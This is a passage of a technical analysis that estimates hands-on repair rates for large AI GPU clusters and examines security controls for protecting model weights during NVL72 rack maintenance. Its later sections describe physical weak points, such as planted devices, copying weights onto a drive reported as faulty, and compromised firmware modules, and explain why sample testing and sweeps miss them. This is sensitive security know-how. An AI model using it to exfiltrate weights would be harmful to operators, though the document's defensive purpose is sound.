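These rates are far below Meta's because IBM counts only whole-server crashes that it attributes to hardware. A leading cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs. Less often, the links or switches between GPUs failed. In both cases, IBM had to take the machine out of the cluster, and the vendor usually repaired or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules, which returned the server to work sooner.

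The most common problem, a GPU's PCIe connection dropping to a fraction of its normal speed, needed no technician. It slowed jobs by up to half, but resetting the device, often by rebooting the virtual machine, fixed it at least 95% of the time. IBM also recommends a reset after a GPU replaces a worn row of memory with a spare one.

If nearly every crash led to a repair, IBM's average crash rate can serve as a rough repair rate. Dividing it by the failure rates of Meta's two research clusters, which use the same generation of GPU, gives 10% for one and 28% for the other. Dividing it by the Llama 3 rate of 3.8 gives 17%, and using IBM's worst case instead of its average gives 43%. These figures compare different companies' clusters, so they indicate only roughly what share of failures need a technician.

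They are also likely to be too low, because some hardware faults never crash a server. In one case, a training job on 96 IBM servers suddenly ran almost three times slower. A faulty power card in one server had triggered a protective limit that cut its GPUs from about 400 watts to 150. The job recovered once the team removed that server, but the power card still needed attention. Gershon and colleagues also describe a failed network port that slowed a job without stopping it.

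### Over 100 removed servers in the OPT run

A count of removed servers can be very misleading, as an older case shows. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, on 992 A100 GPUs, or 124 servers. *OPT* (2022) reports that Meta cycled out more than 100 servers in two months because of hardware failures. That is over 13 per 1,000 server-days, twice the rate of Meta's worse research cluster and about 20 times IBM's average crash rate.

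Cycling out a server meant removing it from the job, not necessarily repairing it. In at least 35 manual restarts, engineers paused the job, ran diagnostics, set aside any suspect servers and resumed from a checkpoint. The paper's estimate of more than 70 additional automatic restarts is based on the difference between the number of removed servers and the number of manual restarts, so these figures cannot independently show how many servers each failure removed.

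Some of the removed servers probably didn't need a technician's visit, because engineers remove suspect servers before they know what is wrong. In the ByteDance incident, for example, only two of the six removed servers had faulty hardware. If every removed server had needed a visit, almost every failure would have required hands-on work.

### What ByteDance's tickets cover

The most direct record of maintenance work comes from another ByteDance cluster, with more than 1,000 GPUs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41% of the cluster's maintenance tickets to hardware faults, 13% to facility or environmental faults, and 46% to software faults.

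The hardware figure could overstate or understate the share of failures that need hands-on work. Staff can close some hardware tickets with a remote reset, which would make the true share lower. Failures that automation fixes may never produce a ticket, and counting them in the total would lower the share further. Some software tickets may lead to a reseat or a part swap before anyone finds the real cause, which would raise it.

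Facility faults bring people into the building but not necessarily to a rack. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that in two Chinese clusters, training certain models raised the server room temperature by about 5°C, and GPUs overheated and reported memory and link errors. Better cooling made these failures much rarer, so one facility repair could prevent many visits to individual racks. The study also found that tracing other infrastructure failures often led to hardware maintenance or replacement, but it gives no figure for how often.

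### The repair model in AIReSim

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a large training job, including automated and manual repair of failed servers. The simulator comes from the University of British Columbia and Meta, so its structure probably reflects how a large operator works. A failed server first goes to automated repair, then to manual repair if automation can't handle the problem. Either kind of repair can fail unnoticed, in which case the server returns to work and may break down again.

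| Input | Default | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Failures traced to a server | 80% | 60–100% |
| Repairs that stay automated | 80% | 70–90% |
| Automated repairs that do not cure the fault | 40% | 20–60% |
| Manual repairs that do not cure the fault | 20% | 10–30% |
| Automated repair time | 2 hours | 1–3 hours |
| Manual repair time | 2 days | 1–3 days |
| Servers with a persistent fault | 15% | 10–20% |
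| Failures per 1,000 server-days, ordinary server | 10 | 5–50 |

Pattabiraman and colleagues call these values hypothetical and say they do not come from observations of Meta's infrastructure. The failure rates are the only values they describe as consistent with a public record, that of Llama 3.

Even the simulator's default failure rates are hard to reconcile with the Llama 3 record. The default for an ordinary server is 2.6 times the Llama 3 average of 3.8. Servers with a persistent fault have an additional failure rate of five times the ordinary default, which brings the starting average across all servers to 17.5. The team also checked the simulator's results against internal Meta data, but that check does not show that the default inputs were measured.

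With the model's default values, 20% of repairs are manual. If the 20% of failures that software cannot trace to a server lead to no repair, the manual share of all failures is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Across the tested ranges, that share could be anywhere from 6% to 30%. In the model, manual repair means human labour, some of which could be done at a desk.

The model also helps with a question about counting. Suppose a server has a persistent fault and goes to repair each time it fails. The chance that one round of repair cures it is

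0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64

On average, the fault then causes 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, failures and 0.2 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.31, manual repairs. Ineffective repairs increase failures and manual repairs in the same proportion, so the manual share stays at 20%. A measured failure rate already includes servers that return to work and fail again, so adding a separate allowance for them would count the same visits twice.

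In the simulation, changing the repair inputs had little effect on training time. Training time depended mainly on how long the job took to restart and how long it waited to take over servers from other work. This may help explain why operators publish so much about restarts and so little about repairs. With enough spare servers, the share of failures that need a technician barely affects the training schedule, but it largely determines how many people need access to the racks.

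### Low, middle and high hands-on shares

These estimates are shares of all interruptions, including those from software, so they can be multiplied directly by the failure rates of 2.3, 3.8 and 6.4.

**The low estimate is 0.2.** IBM's average crash rate implies 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which Meta research cluster the failure rate comes from. Lablup's three lost GPUs imply 0.18. The AIReSim defaults give 0.16 to 0.20, but they are weak evidence because they are assumptions. The low estimate suits an operator whose automation clears most faults and who leaves doubtful servers out of the job instead of opening them. It probably misses some repairs to servers that slowed down without crashing.

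The **middle estimate of 0.4** rests mainly on ByteDance's hardware tickets, which give 0.41, and is close to the midpoint of the range from Lablup's failures. Its main weakness is that ByteDance's figure is based on tickets rather than all failures. The share of failures that need a technician would be lower if automation resolves many of them before anyone opens a ticket.

**The high estimate is 0.6.** Lablup's upper figure is 0.59. Meta attributes 78% of the interruptions in its Llama 3 and 32,000-GPU jobs to hardware. If 67% to 82% of those needed physical work, as with Meta's repeatedly failing servers, the share of all interruptions needing it would be 0.52 to 0.64. The 67% to 82% range comes from the most stubborn faults, so 0.6 is more likely to be too high than too low, but it could fit an operator that routinely reseats parts, as Google does.

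Combining each share with the matching failure rate gives the number of failures that need hands-on repair:

| Case | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Hands-on share | Hands-on repairs per 1,000 server-days | Repairs per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Middle | 3.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 19 |
| High | 6.4 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 48 |

IBM's average of 0.66 is between the low and middle cases, and its worst case of 1.6 is slightly above the middle case. The middle case may therefore be somewhat high for a mature cluster, although IBM's figures leave out repairs to servers that never crashed. The high case is a pessimistic combination, because a surge in failures can come from a driver bug that needs no technician.

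Faults that never interrupt a job, such as slow servers, worn memory and predicted failures, add to these numbers. ByteDance uses software to warn of GPUs that are about to run out of spare memory rows, and 80% of its alerts proved correct. The other 20% can still lead to diagnostics and manual inspection of a working GPU. Lablup's 17 failures already include some cases of slow performance, so adding a full allowance for slow servers to its upper figure would count some of them twice.

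When the operator tests a server before returning it to service, a failed repair also adds a visit to the total without causing a new interruption. If each manual repair had a 20% chance of failing, as AIReSim assumes, each successful repair would take an average of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, visits.

New hardware probably needs more technician visits per repair. When Nvidia's H200 became generally available, Google's diagnostic software diagnosed 72% of repair cases correctly, and four months later it diagnosed 94% correctly. If each wrong diagnosis led to one extra visit, the average would fall from 1.28 visits per repair to 1.06.

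New hardware's effect on the share of failures that need a technician is less clear. Manufacturing defects require replacements, while immature drivers and firmware cause failures that a reset or an update can fix. The share also depends on the operator's policy. The team that trained TeleChat2, a Chinese language model, responded to hardware failures by adopting stricter standards for replacing parts, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Replacing suspect parts early can reduce interruptions while increasing the share of faults that need a technician.

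## Network link failures and Microsoft's repair sequence

The estimates so far of hands-on repairs are based mostly on events that stopped a job or took a server out of service. Many network faults do neither, because traffic can take another route. They still need repair, so they belong in the last term of the rack-visit calculation, which covers faults that never interrupt a job.

Link failures should be estimated separately partly because clusters have so many links. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a cluster of about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs with two layers of switches, which needs 18,432 transceivers of 800 gigabits per second and 27,648 larger ones that each serve two links. That is 2.5 transceivers and two optical links per GPU, and a third layer of switches would add more. Google's TPU v4 design has 1.5 optical links per chip, not counting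 its ordinary data-centre network.

Links also fail differently from most server parts. Many flap, meaning they repeatedly go down and come back up. Dirt on the end of a fibre is a common cause, and its effect changes with temperature, humidity and vibration, so a link can work normally by the time a technician arrives. When the fault persists, technicians usually fix it by hand.

### The five-step repair sequence

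Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how technicians repair links in Microsoft's data centres. The authors are building robots for some of this work, but people still do most of it. When software detects a bad link, it opens a ticket, and a technician takes the next step in this sequence:

1. Reseat the transceiver. The technician unplugs it, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in, which restarts the module and can restore a poor electrical contact.
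2. Clean the transceiver and the fibre ends. An 800-gigabit link uses eight fibres in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them.
3. Replace the transceiver.
4. Replace the cable. This usually means laying new fibre in the trunks beside and above the racks, then cleaning the new connections.
5. Replace the network card, the switch or the line card, a removable board that holds some of a switch's ports.

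Some cables come with transceivers permanently attached, so technicians cannot clean the connection and have to skip the second step.

Hong and colleagues call reseating "surprisingly effective" but say that network faults often take several attempts to fix. The link goes back into use after each attempt, and if a new ticket is opened within a set period, the repair moves to the next step. If the link doesn't flap again until after that period, the repair presumably starts over with a reseat.

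One fault can therefore lead to five tickets. Microsoft does not publish the success rate of each step, but if every step cured half of the faults that reached it, the average would be

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 1.9 visits per fault

With a success rate of 70% at each step, the average would be 1.4. Either figure could be too low, because the two ends of a link are often in different racks, and a technician who has to reseat or clean both ends then makes two rack visits. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, describe a common layout in which the two ends are up to 50 metres apart.

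Better diagnosis can avoid some of this work. In OpenAI's network, software on the servers tests every link once a millisecond by sending data to a switch and back. If the nearest switch responds but the one beyond it does not, the fault is between the two switches, and nobody needs to open the server.

Most physical repairs at Microsoft take days, but technicians complete high-priority ones within hours. Patel and Nishball say repairs to broken GPU servers take several hours at best and often days.

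### Faults caused by repair work

Repairing one link can disturb others. Technicians often have to move neighbouring cables to reach a transceiver, which can make those links lose data. In dense racks, some technicians find it easier to pull a transceiver out by its cable than to get a finger behind it. Hong and colleagues call the resulting faults cascading failures. Most are temporary, but some are permanent.

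OpenAI's operators used to take a flapping link out of service until someone had repaired and tested it. They now leave links in service during repairs, because the network software stops using any link that drops and resumes only after repeated tests succeed. According to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, this software behaviour also protects the training job when a technician disturbs neighbouring links.

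If one repair in ten caused another fault that needed a visit, total visits would rise by about 11% (1 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11). No operator appears to publish the real proportion. Hong and colleagues give the risk of repairs causing new faults as one reason why data centres do little preventive work and mostly wait for hardware to fail.

### The five-year assumption and measured failure rates

The assumption cited in *MCCL*, that a link between a network card and its first switch lasts five years on average, comes from Patel and Nishball. For a large cluster, it gives:

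100,000 links ÷ (5 × 365 days) = 54.8 failures a day, or one every 26.3 minutes

Patel and Nishball introduce the five-year figure with "even if", as an illustration rather than a measurement. They also give a calculation for servers that combine two links in one transceiver, which halves the number of units to 50,000. With an assumed life of four years, a failure occurs every 42 minutes, or 34 times a day. Both calculations leave out the links between switches.

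Three large operators have released figures that can replace the assumption:

- **Google:** Ryohei Urata, who works on the company's optical hardware, gave a daily failure rate of 0.004% of optical links in a talk covered by Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). This is close to the 0.005% that Zu and colleagues reported for cables between TPU v4 chips.
- **Alibaba:** Each month, 0.057% of the links between network cards and their first switches fail, according to a survey by Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.
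- **Meta:** Across the company's data centres, one common type of plug-in transceiver averages 550,000 hours between failures for each 400-gigabit port, as Patel and colleagues report from a conference talk. With a port at each end, a link would average 275,000 hours.

| Basis | Average time to failure per link | Failures a day, 100,000 links | Failures a day, 200,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year assumption | 5 years | 55 | 110 |
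| Meta | 31 years | 8.7 | 17 |
| Google | 68 years | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba | 146 years | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The five-year assumption is therefore too pessimistic by a factor of 6 to 29. The last column is for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with two optical links each, as in the GB300 design. The figures in the Meta row could be too low for that design, because an 800-gigabit link may count as two 400-gigabit ports at each end.

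The three operators may define failure differently, and none says how many flaps its figure includes. Flaps are far more common than lasting failures. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a network for about 64,000 GPUs with ten flaps a minute, or 14,400 a day. Nvidia based that rate on conservative worst-case estimates from real clusters, and observed such rates only a small fraction of the time. At Google's failure rate, the same network would have only a handful of failures a day.

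Borrill reproduces an industry slide of unconfirmed origin that shows a much lower flap rate. The assumed rates for each optical module are one flap per 300,000 hours and one lasting failure per 10 million hours, a ratio of 33 to 1. The slide is weak evidence, partly because its figures conflict. For a 2024 cluster with over a million modules, it lists seven days between lasting failures, but the assumed rate implies about seven hours.

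Nvidia's worst case has over 1,000 times as many flaps per link as the slide shows. Because the range is so wide, a flap count is a poor guide to the amount of repair work. The number of technician visits depends on how much flapping an operator tolerates before opening a ticket.

### Why few link failures stop a job

Switches and cables caused 5.3% to 8.4% of interruptions in Meta's two large training jobs. At 100,000 GPUs, they would cause 1.5 to 4 interruptions a day, compared with 55 link failures a day under the five-year assumption.

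Using the measured rates removes most of that gap. The about 100,000 links between servers and their first switches would together fail 1.9 to 8.7 times a day. These are the links most likely to stop a job. In the H100 servers that Patel and Nishball describe, each GPU has one network card and no alternative path, so one failed transceiver can put the whole server out of use.

Failures between switches account for much of the remaining difference, because the network can usually route traffic around them. Cable type may matter too. Each of Meta's Llama 3 racks had its own switch, so short copper cables could connect the servers to it. Patel and Nishball say copper cables flap and fail less often than optical ones.

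Some link faults may be counted under other causes. A bad link can produce a communication timeout, and timeouts caused 9.0% of interruptions in Meta's later job. If every timeout had been a link fault, the later job's rate would imply about four network interruptions a day at 100,000 GPUs instead of 1.5.

Other operators report similar or higher shares. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on surviving network faults, cites such faults as the cause of 8.3% of failures in some Microsoft Azure clusters and 15.8% of training failures at Alibaba. Network cards account for 9.1 percentage points of Alibaba's figure and optics for 6.7, so the optics share alone is close to Meta's share for switches and cables.

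Link failures interrupt jobs even less often in OpenAI's network, which splits each network card's capacity across four or eight ports that lead to separate switches. Losing one of eight ports reduces the card's bandwidth by about 12%, and the job continues. If the port stays down, operators remove the server and report it for repair. A fault in the card's own transceiver can still stop the job because it cuts off all the ports at once, but such faults are rare.

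### Rack visits for link repairs

Two links per GPU and 1.9 visits per fault give a rough estimate for 100,000 GPUs:

| Case | Link failures a day | Rack visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low (Alibaba's rate) | 3.7 | 7 |
| Middle (Google's rate) | 8 | 15 |
| High (Meta's rate) | 17 | 33 |

The middle case for servers was 19 hands-on repairs a day, or about 24 visits at 1.25 visits per repair. Links could therefore increase the number of visits by more than half. The server estimate already includes a few of these link faults because they interrupt jobs, but the link estimate leaves out flapping links that led to a reseat but that the operators did not count as failures.

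Network design also affects the number of repairs. OpenAI's design connects over 100,000 GPUs with two layers of switches and needs two-thirds as many optical modules as a three-layer network with the same capacity. Fewer modules should mean fewer repairs, even if each module is no more reliable.

### Optics built into the switch

A plug-in transceiver sits at the front of a switch, 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip. Co-packaged optics move the parts that convert electrical signals into light into the same package as the chip. This shortens the electrical path and removes the socket, so there is no transceiver to reseat. However, a technician cannot replace a failed optical part separately, so a fault that once required a new transceiver could require a new switch.

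Not every fault would have that result. Lasers are often the part that fails most, and most co-packaged designs keep them in a separate plug-in unit. The switches still have fibre connectors at the front, which collect dust and need cleaning.

The best public data come from Meta's tests of 15 Broadcom switches. In October 2025, Broadcom claimed one million port-hours without a flap, according to StorageNewsletter's *Broadcom Showcases Industry Quality and Reliability of Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). Each switch has the equivalent of 128 ports of 400 gigabits, so 15 switches reach a million port-hours in about three weeks.

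Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days. Patel and colleagues report an average of 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 550,000 for the plug-in transceivers. For a switch with 128 ports, that would reduce failures from about two a year to 0.4. But that average implies only about six failures during the test, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 times.

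The test provides even less evidence of how often a whole switch would need replacing. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said that none of the failures had been unserviceable, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025) coverage of his talk. Patel and colleagues cite an unserviceable failure rate of 0.06% and say each such failure affects 64 ports of 800 gigabits. That percentage is hard to reconcile with Alduino's statement, and its basis is unclear.

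Even with no unserviceable failures, the test covered only 13.4 switch-years:

15 million port-hours ÷ 128 ports ÷ 8,760 hours = 13.4 years

At 95% confidence, this rules out only rates above about 0.22 failures per switch per year. OpenAI's two-layer design for 131,072 GPUs would use 6,144 switches of the same capacity. At that rate, technicians would replace almost four switches a day. The actual number is probably much lower, but the test is too small to show it.

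By March 2026, Meta had logged over 50 million device-hours in a second phase of testing. Early results still favoured co-packaged optics, but Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Alduino wanted longer-term data and that Meta was exploring designs that technicians could repair on site. Nvidia claims a tenfold improvement in cluster resiliency, which Lumentum's *Reliability Becomes the New Currency* repeats. Both companies sell parts for these systems, and the resiliency figure cannot be converted directly into a number of rack visits.

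Co-packaged optics would probably reduce the number of technician visits, given the measured improvement, but make the rare switch replacement much more disruptive. A technician replacing a switch has to disconnect and reconnect all its fibres, and could introduce dirt or disturb a cable with each one. In the GB300 design, co-packaged switches would remove the 27,648 plug-in transceivers at the switches but leave the 18,432 at the servers, so technicians would still have to open server racks to reseat, clean and replace them.

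## Swapping parts in an Nvidia NVL72 rack, and controlling what enters and leaves

Replacing a failed GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 requires a lift, a pump and a cylinder of nitrogen, and three working GPUs leave the rack along with the failed one. Any of these items could hide a device or carry data, so a secure site has to decide which to check, keep inside or destroy.

The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in a single rack. They sit in 18 removable compute trays, each a complete server with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Copper cables, bundled into cartridges at the back of the rack, run from every GPU to every switch tray. Power comes through a shared metal bar called a busbar, and liquid coolant flows through shared pipes called a manifold.

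The successor, the GB300 NVL72, keeps this layout. Nvidia's *Appendix B*, part of a guide to GB300 clusters, lists 18 compute trays and 36 processors per rack. The main change for repair work is in the network ports. According to Nvidia, a GB200 tray has nine: four for training traffic, four on a pair of BlueField-3 network cards, and one ordinary LAN port. A GB300 tray has only one BlueField-3 card, so a technician has fewer cables to unplug. Nvidia's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* says the GB300 therefore lacks the GB200's bonded connections, in which two links act as one. A bonded pair usually keeps working if one link fails, so the change could make some network repairs more urgent.

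### Replacing a compute tray

Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (2025) explains how customers can replace power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. For other parts, customers have to contact Nvidia. Lenovo, which sells its own version of the GB300 rack, also publishes instructions for the trays.

Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists 15 replaceable parts. These include the compute tray but not individual GPUs, so a failed GPU requires replacing the whole tray. Lenovo reserves ten of the 15 parts for trained technicians. The cache drive is not one of the ten, although it is among the parts most likely to hold model weights. Lenovo seems to base the training requirement on physical danger and difficulty, not on the sensitivity of the data.

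Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* describes the removal in roughly these steps:

1. Power off the tray and unplug its power and external cables.
2. Slide the tray out, release the latches and place it on a lift.
3. Cover the four NVLink connectors and two coolant fittings at the back, and take off the side rails.
4. Drain the coolant by blowing compressed air through the tray for about five minutes.
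5. Fill the coolant channels with nitrogen, and attach a tag with the date, pressure, coolant type and technician's name.
6. Make sure that all drives are out of the tray, then seal it in a bag with a tamper label and pack it for return.

Fitting the new tray largely reverses these steps. Under Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, the technician can first check the nitrogen pressure for signs of a leak. The technician then pumps in coolant until the air bubbles stop, attaches the rails, inspects the connectors and slides the tray into place. If a connector is damaged or dirty, the technician has to use a different tray. The nitrogen check tests only the coolant channels, so it would not reveal whether someone had altered the tray's electronics.

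Draining the old tray takes about five minutes, and the stress test that Nvidia recommends after servicing takes about 20 minutes. The lifting, filling, cabling and checking have no stated durations, but one to two hours seems a plausible rough estimate for the whole job. Staff can spend less time at the rack by filling the new tray with coolant before they remove the old one.

The coolant and nitrogen stations should be inside the protected area. Otherwise, staff would have to take the failed tray out of the area before they finished preparing it, possibly with its drives still inside.

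At the middle H100 rate of 0.48 failures per 1,000 accelerators a day and a hands-on share of 0.4, one rack would need:

72 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000 × 0.4 = 0.014 hands-on repairs a day, or one every 72 days

The low estimate gives one every 240 days, and the high estimate gives one every 29 days. A newer and denser design may not match the H100 rates, and these estimates exclude most repairs to network links.

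Several faults in the same rack would take longer to repair than the same number spread over several racks. Lenovo warns technicians not to extend more than one tray at a time, because the rack could tip over, so two teams cannot pull trays from one rack at once.

### Healthy GPUs that go offline

Repairing a failed GPU takes seven healthy ones out of use in an older eight-GPU server and three in an NVL72 rack. Other NVL72 repairs affect anywhere from no GPUs to the whole rack.

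| Part | What the technician disconnects | Main tools | Healthy GPUs offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | Power, network cables, coolant, NVLink | Lift, air compressor, pump, nitrogen, torque screwdriver | 3 |
| NVLink switch tray | Power, cables, coolant, NVLink | The same | Up to 72 |
| Cache drive | The drive | None | 4, or none with a hot swap |
| Power supply | The power supply | None | None |
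| Power management module | The module and one network cable | None | None |

A switch tray contains no GPUs, but it carries about a ninth of the NVLink traffic for every GPU in the rack. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* requires the technician to power off the tray and disconnect all its cables, using the same coolant, nitrogen and lifting equipment as for a compute tray. The GPUs might continue at lower speed with the remaining eight switch trays, but a cautious operator would move the training job elsewhere before the swap, which would take all 72 healthy GPUs out of use. Replacing a cable cartridge or the coolant manifold could also take all 72 out of use.

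The procedure for replacing a drive depends on the supplier. Nvidia has the technician power down the compute tray, press a button to eject the drive, insert the new one and restart the tray. An administrator then rebuilds the array, a group of drives that the server treats as one. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* allow a hot swap, in which technicians replace suitably marked drives while the rack is running, if the operating system supports it. A hot swap keeps the tray's four GPUs working, but the technician handles storage in a running server whose memory may hold part of a model.

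Power supplies are easier to replace because the rack has more than it needs. Nvidia allows technicians to replace one during operation as long as at least four power shelves are healthy. Technicians can also remove the power management module without stopping the supplies. The module contains firmware and connects to the management network, so swapping it can introduce a compromised device without interrupting training.

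### Checking the spare

A replacement compute tray brings much more than one GPU into the cluster. According to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, a tray can have one BlueField-3 card, two other network adapters and a controller for remote management. Including the four GPUs and two processors, at least ten devices run their own firmware or software. An attacker who tampered with any of them could gain a foothold inside the cluster.

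*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force (2026), sets out how an operator could check such parts. The task force is a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists on how to reach RAND's highest security level. Under the draft, staff would physically inspect critical hardware before its first use and at intervals afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the security features work.

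Testing a sample of trays works well for finding a fault that affects the whole delivery, but poorly for finding one altered tray. If staff test 10% of the trays, they have a 90% chance of missing a single altered tray. Even with ten altered trays in a large delivery, the chance of missing all ten is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Inspecting every critical part therefore matters more against a targeted attack, although a skilled attacker might hide a change from an X-ray.

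Firmware checks can cover every accelerator at little extra cost. The draft relies on two related methods:

- **Signed firmware.** The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the accelerator refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. It has to do so even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.
- **Attestation.** As the accelerator starts, it records measurements of the firmware that it loads. It signs this record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Another computer then checks the signature and compares the measurements with approved values.

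An old firmware version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, but the attestation record shows which version is running, so the operator can refuse the flawed one. The operator should also compare the chip's identity with the supplier's shipping record. Otherwise, a genuine chip from the wrong source could pass attestation.

Both methods could miss a small listening device soldered to the board beside a genuine chip. The draft's attestation rule applies only to AI accelerators in Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks where systems have direct access to protected weights. In a GB300 tray, it would cover the four GPUs but not the other six devices. Thiergart and colleagues leave startup checks for other components to existing government frameworks, so an operator has to combine several sets of rules to cover a whole tray.

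Nvidia's procedure for a new power management module is much simpler. Someone reads the network address from the label and gives it to the administrator, who configures the module. The address helps the administrator find the right device, but it doesn't prove the module's identity, because anyone can copy a label.

### Tools, laptops and firmware updates

NIST uses the term *maintenance tools* for the equipment and software that technicians bring to diagnose or repair a system. CSF Tools' *MA-3* explains that these tools can carry malicious code into a facility, with or without the technician's knowledge.

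FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* reproduces NIST's rules. The operator must approve and monitor maintenance tools, inspect them for unauthorised changes, and check any media that contain diagnostic programs for malicious code. It must also keep maintenance equipment in the facility unless it confirms that the equipment contains none of the organisation's information, wipes or destroys the equipment, or gets an exemption from an authorised official.

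It is easiest to keep most NVL72 tools inside. Lenovo already expects the customer to supply the bulky items, including the lift, air compressor, pump and nitrogen. If a Lenovo technician does the work, Lenovo supplies a set of six hose kits, a torque screwdriver, a screwdriver bit and protective equipment. A site could buy its own set and store it next to the racks, so visiting technicians would bring nothing. Staff would still have to check new coolant and nitrogen deliveries. They should also check battery-powered tools for radios, because the draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices from Red Zones, the hardened areas that contain protected systems.

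A laptop is harder to check than a screwdriver because it can copy data and run unfamiliar software. RAND's rules become stricter at each level:

| RAND level | Rule on devices |
|---|---|
| SL3, against criminal groups and insiders | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, for example monthly; USB ports disabled for devices without approval |
| SL4, against most state operations | No laptops, phones or USB sticks inside or near the protected setup; USB ports removed or filled with epoxy |
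| SL5, against top-priority state operations | Rigorous inspections, for example weekly; no external debugging device on the isolated network, even during an outage |

Technicians can do much of the diagnostic work without an outside laptop. Nvidia's stress test runs on the server itself, and an operator could install other tests in advance. For faults that these tests can't diagnose, the site could keep its own diagnostic computer permanently inside the protected area. At SL4 and above, the operator would need to treat this computer as part of the protected setup, since RAND bans ordinary laptops there.

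Under the port rule, staff have to remove or block the USB ports on every spare tray before installing it. That could complicate a later warranty claim, so the operator should settle this with the supplier before buying the racks.

Firmware creates a similar problem. Lenovo notes that a replacement part may need a firmware update, which customers normally download from its website. That is impossible on a protected network with no internet connection, and a technician cannot simply carry the file in on a USB stick. Operators can update spares in a separate staging room before they enter, then use attestation to confirm the firmware version after installation. They also need a controlled transfer point for updates to equipment already in the rack. The draft SL5 standard requires operators to isolate and screen incoming data, including code, before it reaches internal systems.

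### Why sweeps cannot replace checks on each repair

A sweep is a search for devices that should not be there. If someone plants a device at a random time and the next sweep finds it, it will have been there for an average of 15 days with monthly sweeps, or 3.5 days with weekly ones. At the middle estimate of 19 hands-on repairs a day for 100,000 GPUs, technicians would make about 570 repairs between monthly sweeps and 133 between weekly ones, so finding out who planted the device would be difficult unless the site kept detailed records of each repair.

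Frequent inspections can also create more physical access than the repairs do. RAND suggests that staff at SL5 inspect every device in the isolated network about once a week for signs such as drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. In NVL72 racks, 100,000 GPUs would need:

100,000 ÷ 72 ÷ 7 = 198 rack inspections a day

That is about ten times the middle estimate for repairs. RAND does not specify how far inspectors must open each device. The extra risk may be small if they can see enough from outside the trays, but if they have to pull the trays out, they will disconnect coolant and NVLink 27 times per rack and probably cause some new faults. Cameras, seals and an inspection at the end of each repair could reduce the need to open equipment, though a remote attacker might try to interfere with the cameras.

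Commercial confidential computing protects data while a chip processes it, but Thiergart and colleagues note that its threat model excludes physical attacks. It therefore cannot remove the need to control which devices reach the rack.

### Data that remains in a failed part

The risk from a failed part depends largely on whether it keeps data without power.

| Part | Keeps data without power? | What it may contain |
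|---|---|---|
| GPU memory and main memory | No | Model weights, training data and encryption keys while running |
| Cache drives | Yes | Checkpoints and training data |
| Boot drive | Yes | Operating system, logs and login credentials |
| BlueField-3 card | Yes | Its own software, settings and logs |
| GPU and controller firmware chips | Yes | Firmware, settings and device keys |
| Switch tray | Partly | Switch software, settings and logs |
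| Power supply and management module | Partly | Firmware and network settings |

Ordinary memory normally loses its contents within seconds or minutes of losing power. A compute tray must drain for at least five minutes before anyone can pack it, so a technician who follows the procedure would usually leave enough time for the data to disappear. An operator at a high security level would still want to clear the memory deliberately and record having done so.

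Drives are a much larger concern. An example in Nvidia's manual lists a compute tray with four 3.84-terabyte cache drives and a 1.92-terabyte boot drive. Each cache drive has almost three times the capacity needed to store Lablup's 1,295-gigabyte checkpoint. A drive would not normally contain a complete model, but someone with access could copy one onto it before reporting it as faulty.

Lenovo requires technicians to remove the drives before returning a tray, but it does not tell them to remove the BlueField-3 card, which is a small computer with its own flash storage. The operator should erase that storage separately or confirm that it has never held sensitive data.

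When technicians without the required clearance work on a system, NIST's maintenance rules also require staff to clear the volatile memory and remove or disconnect all permanent storage before the work starts. FedRAMP requires this at its Class D level but requires only an escort and supervision at Class C. If staff cannot clear or remove a component, the operator needs an alternative control. This would probably happen often with an NVL72 tray that has firmware chips on its boards.

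### Returning a part or destroying it

Manufacturers generally want parts that fail under warranty sent back. Nvidia's instructions for replacing a cache drive end with the customer returning the old drive in the new drive's packaging. A returned part helps the manufacturer find defects and may contain components worth reusing, but any data still on it leaves the operator's control.

NIST's standard for protecting sensitive government information at contractors requires operators to sanitise equipment, erasing its data, before off-site maintenance. This includes warranty work, according to CSF Tools' *3.7*. RAND includes the standard, or an equivalent, from SL3 upwards.

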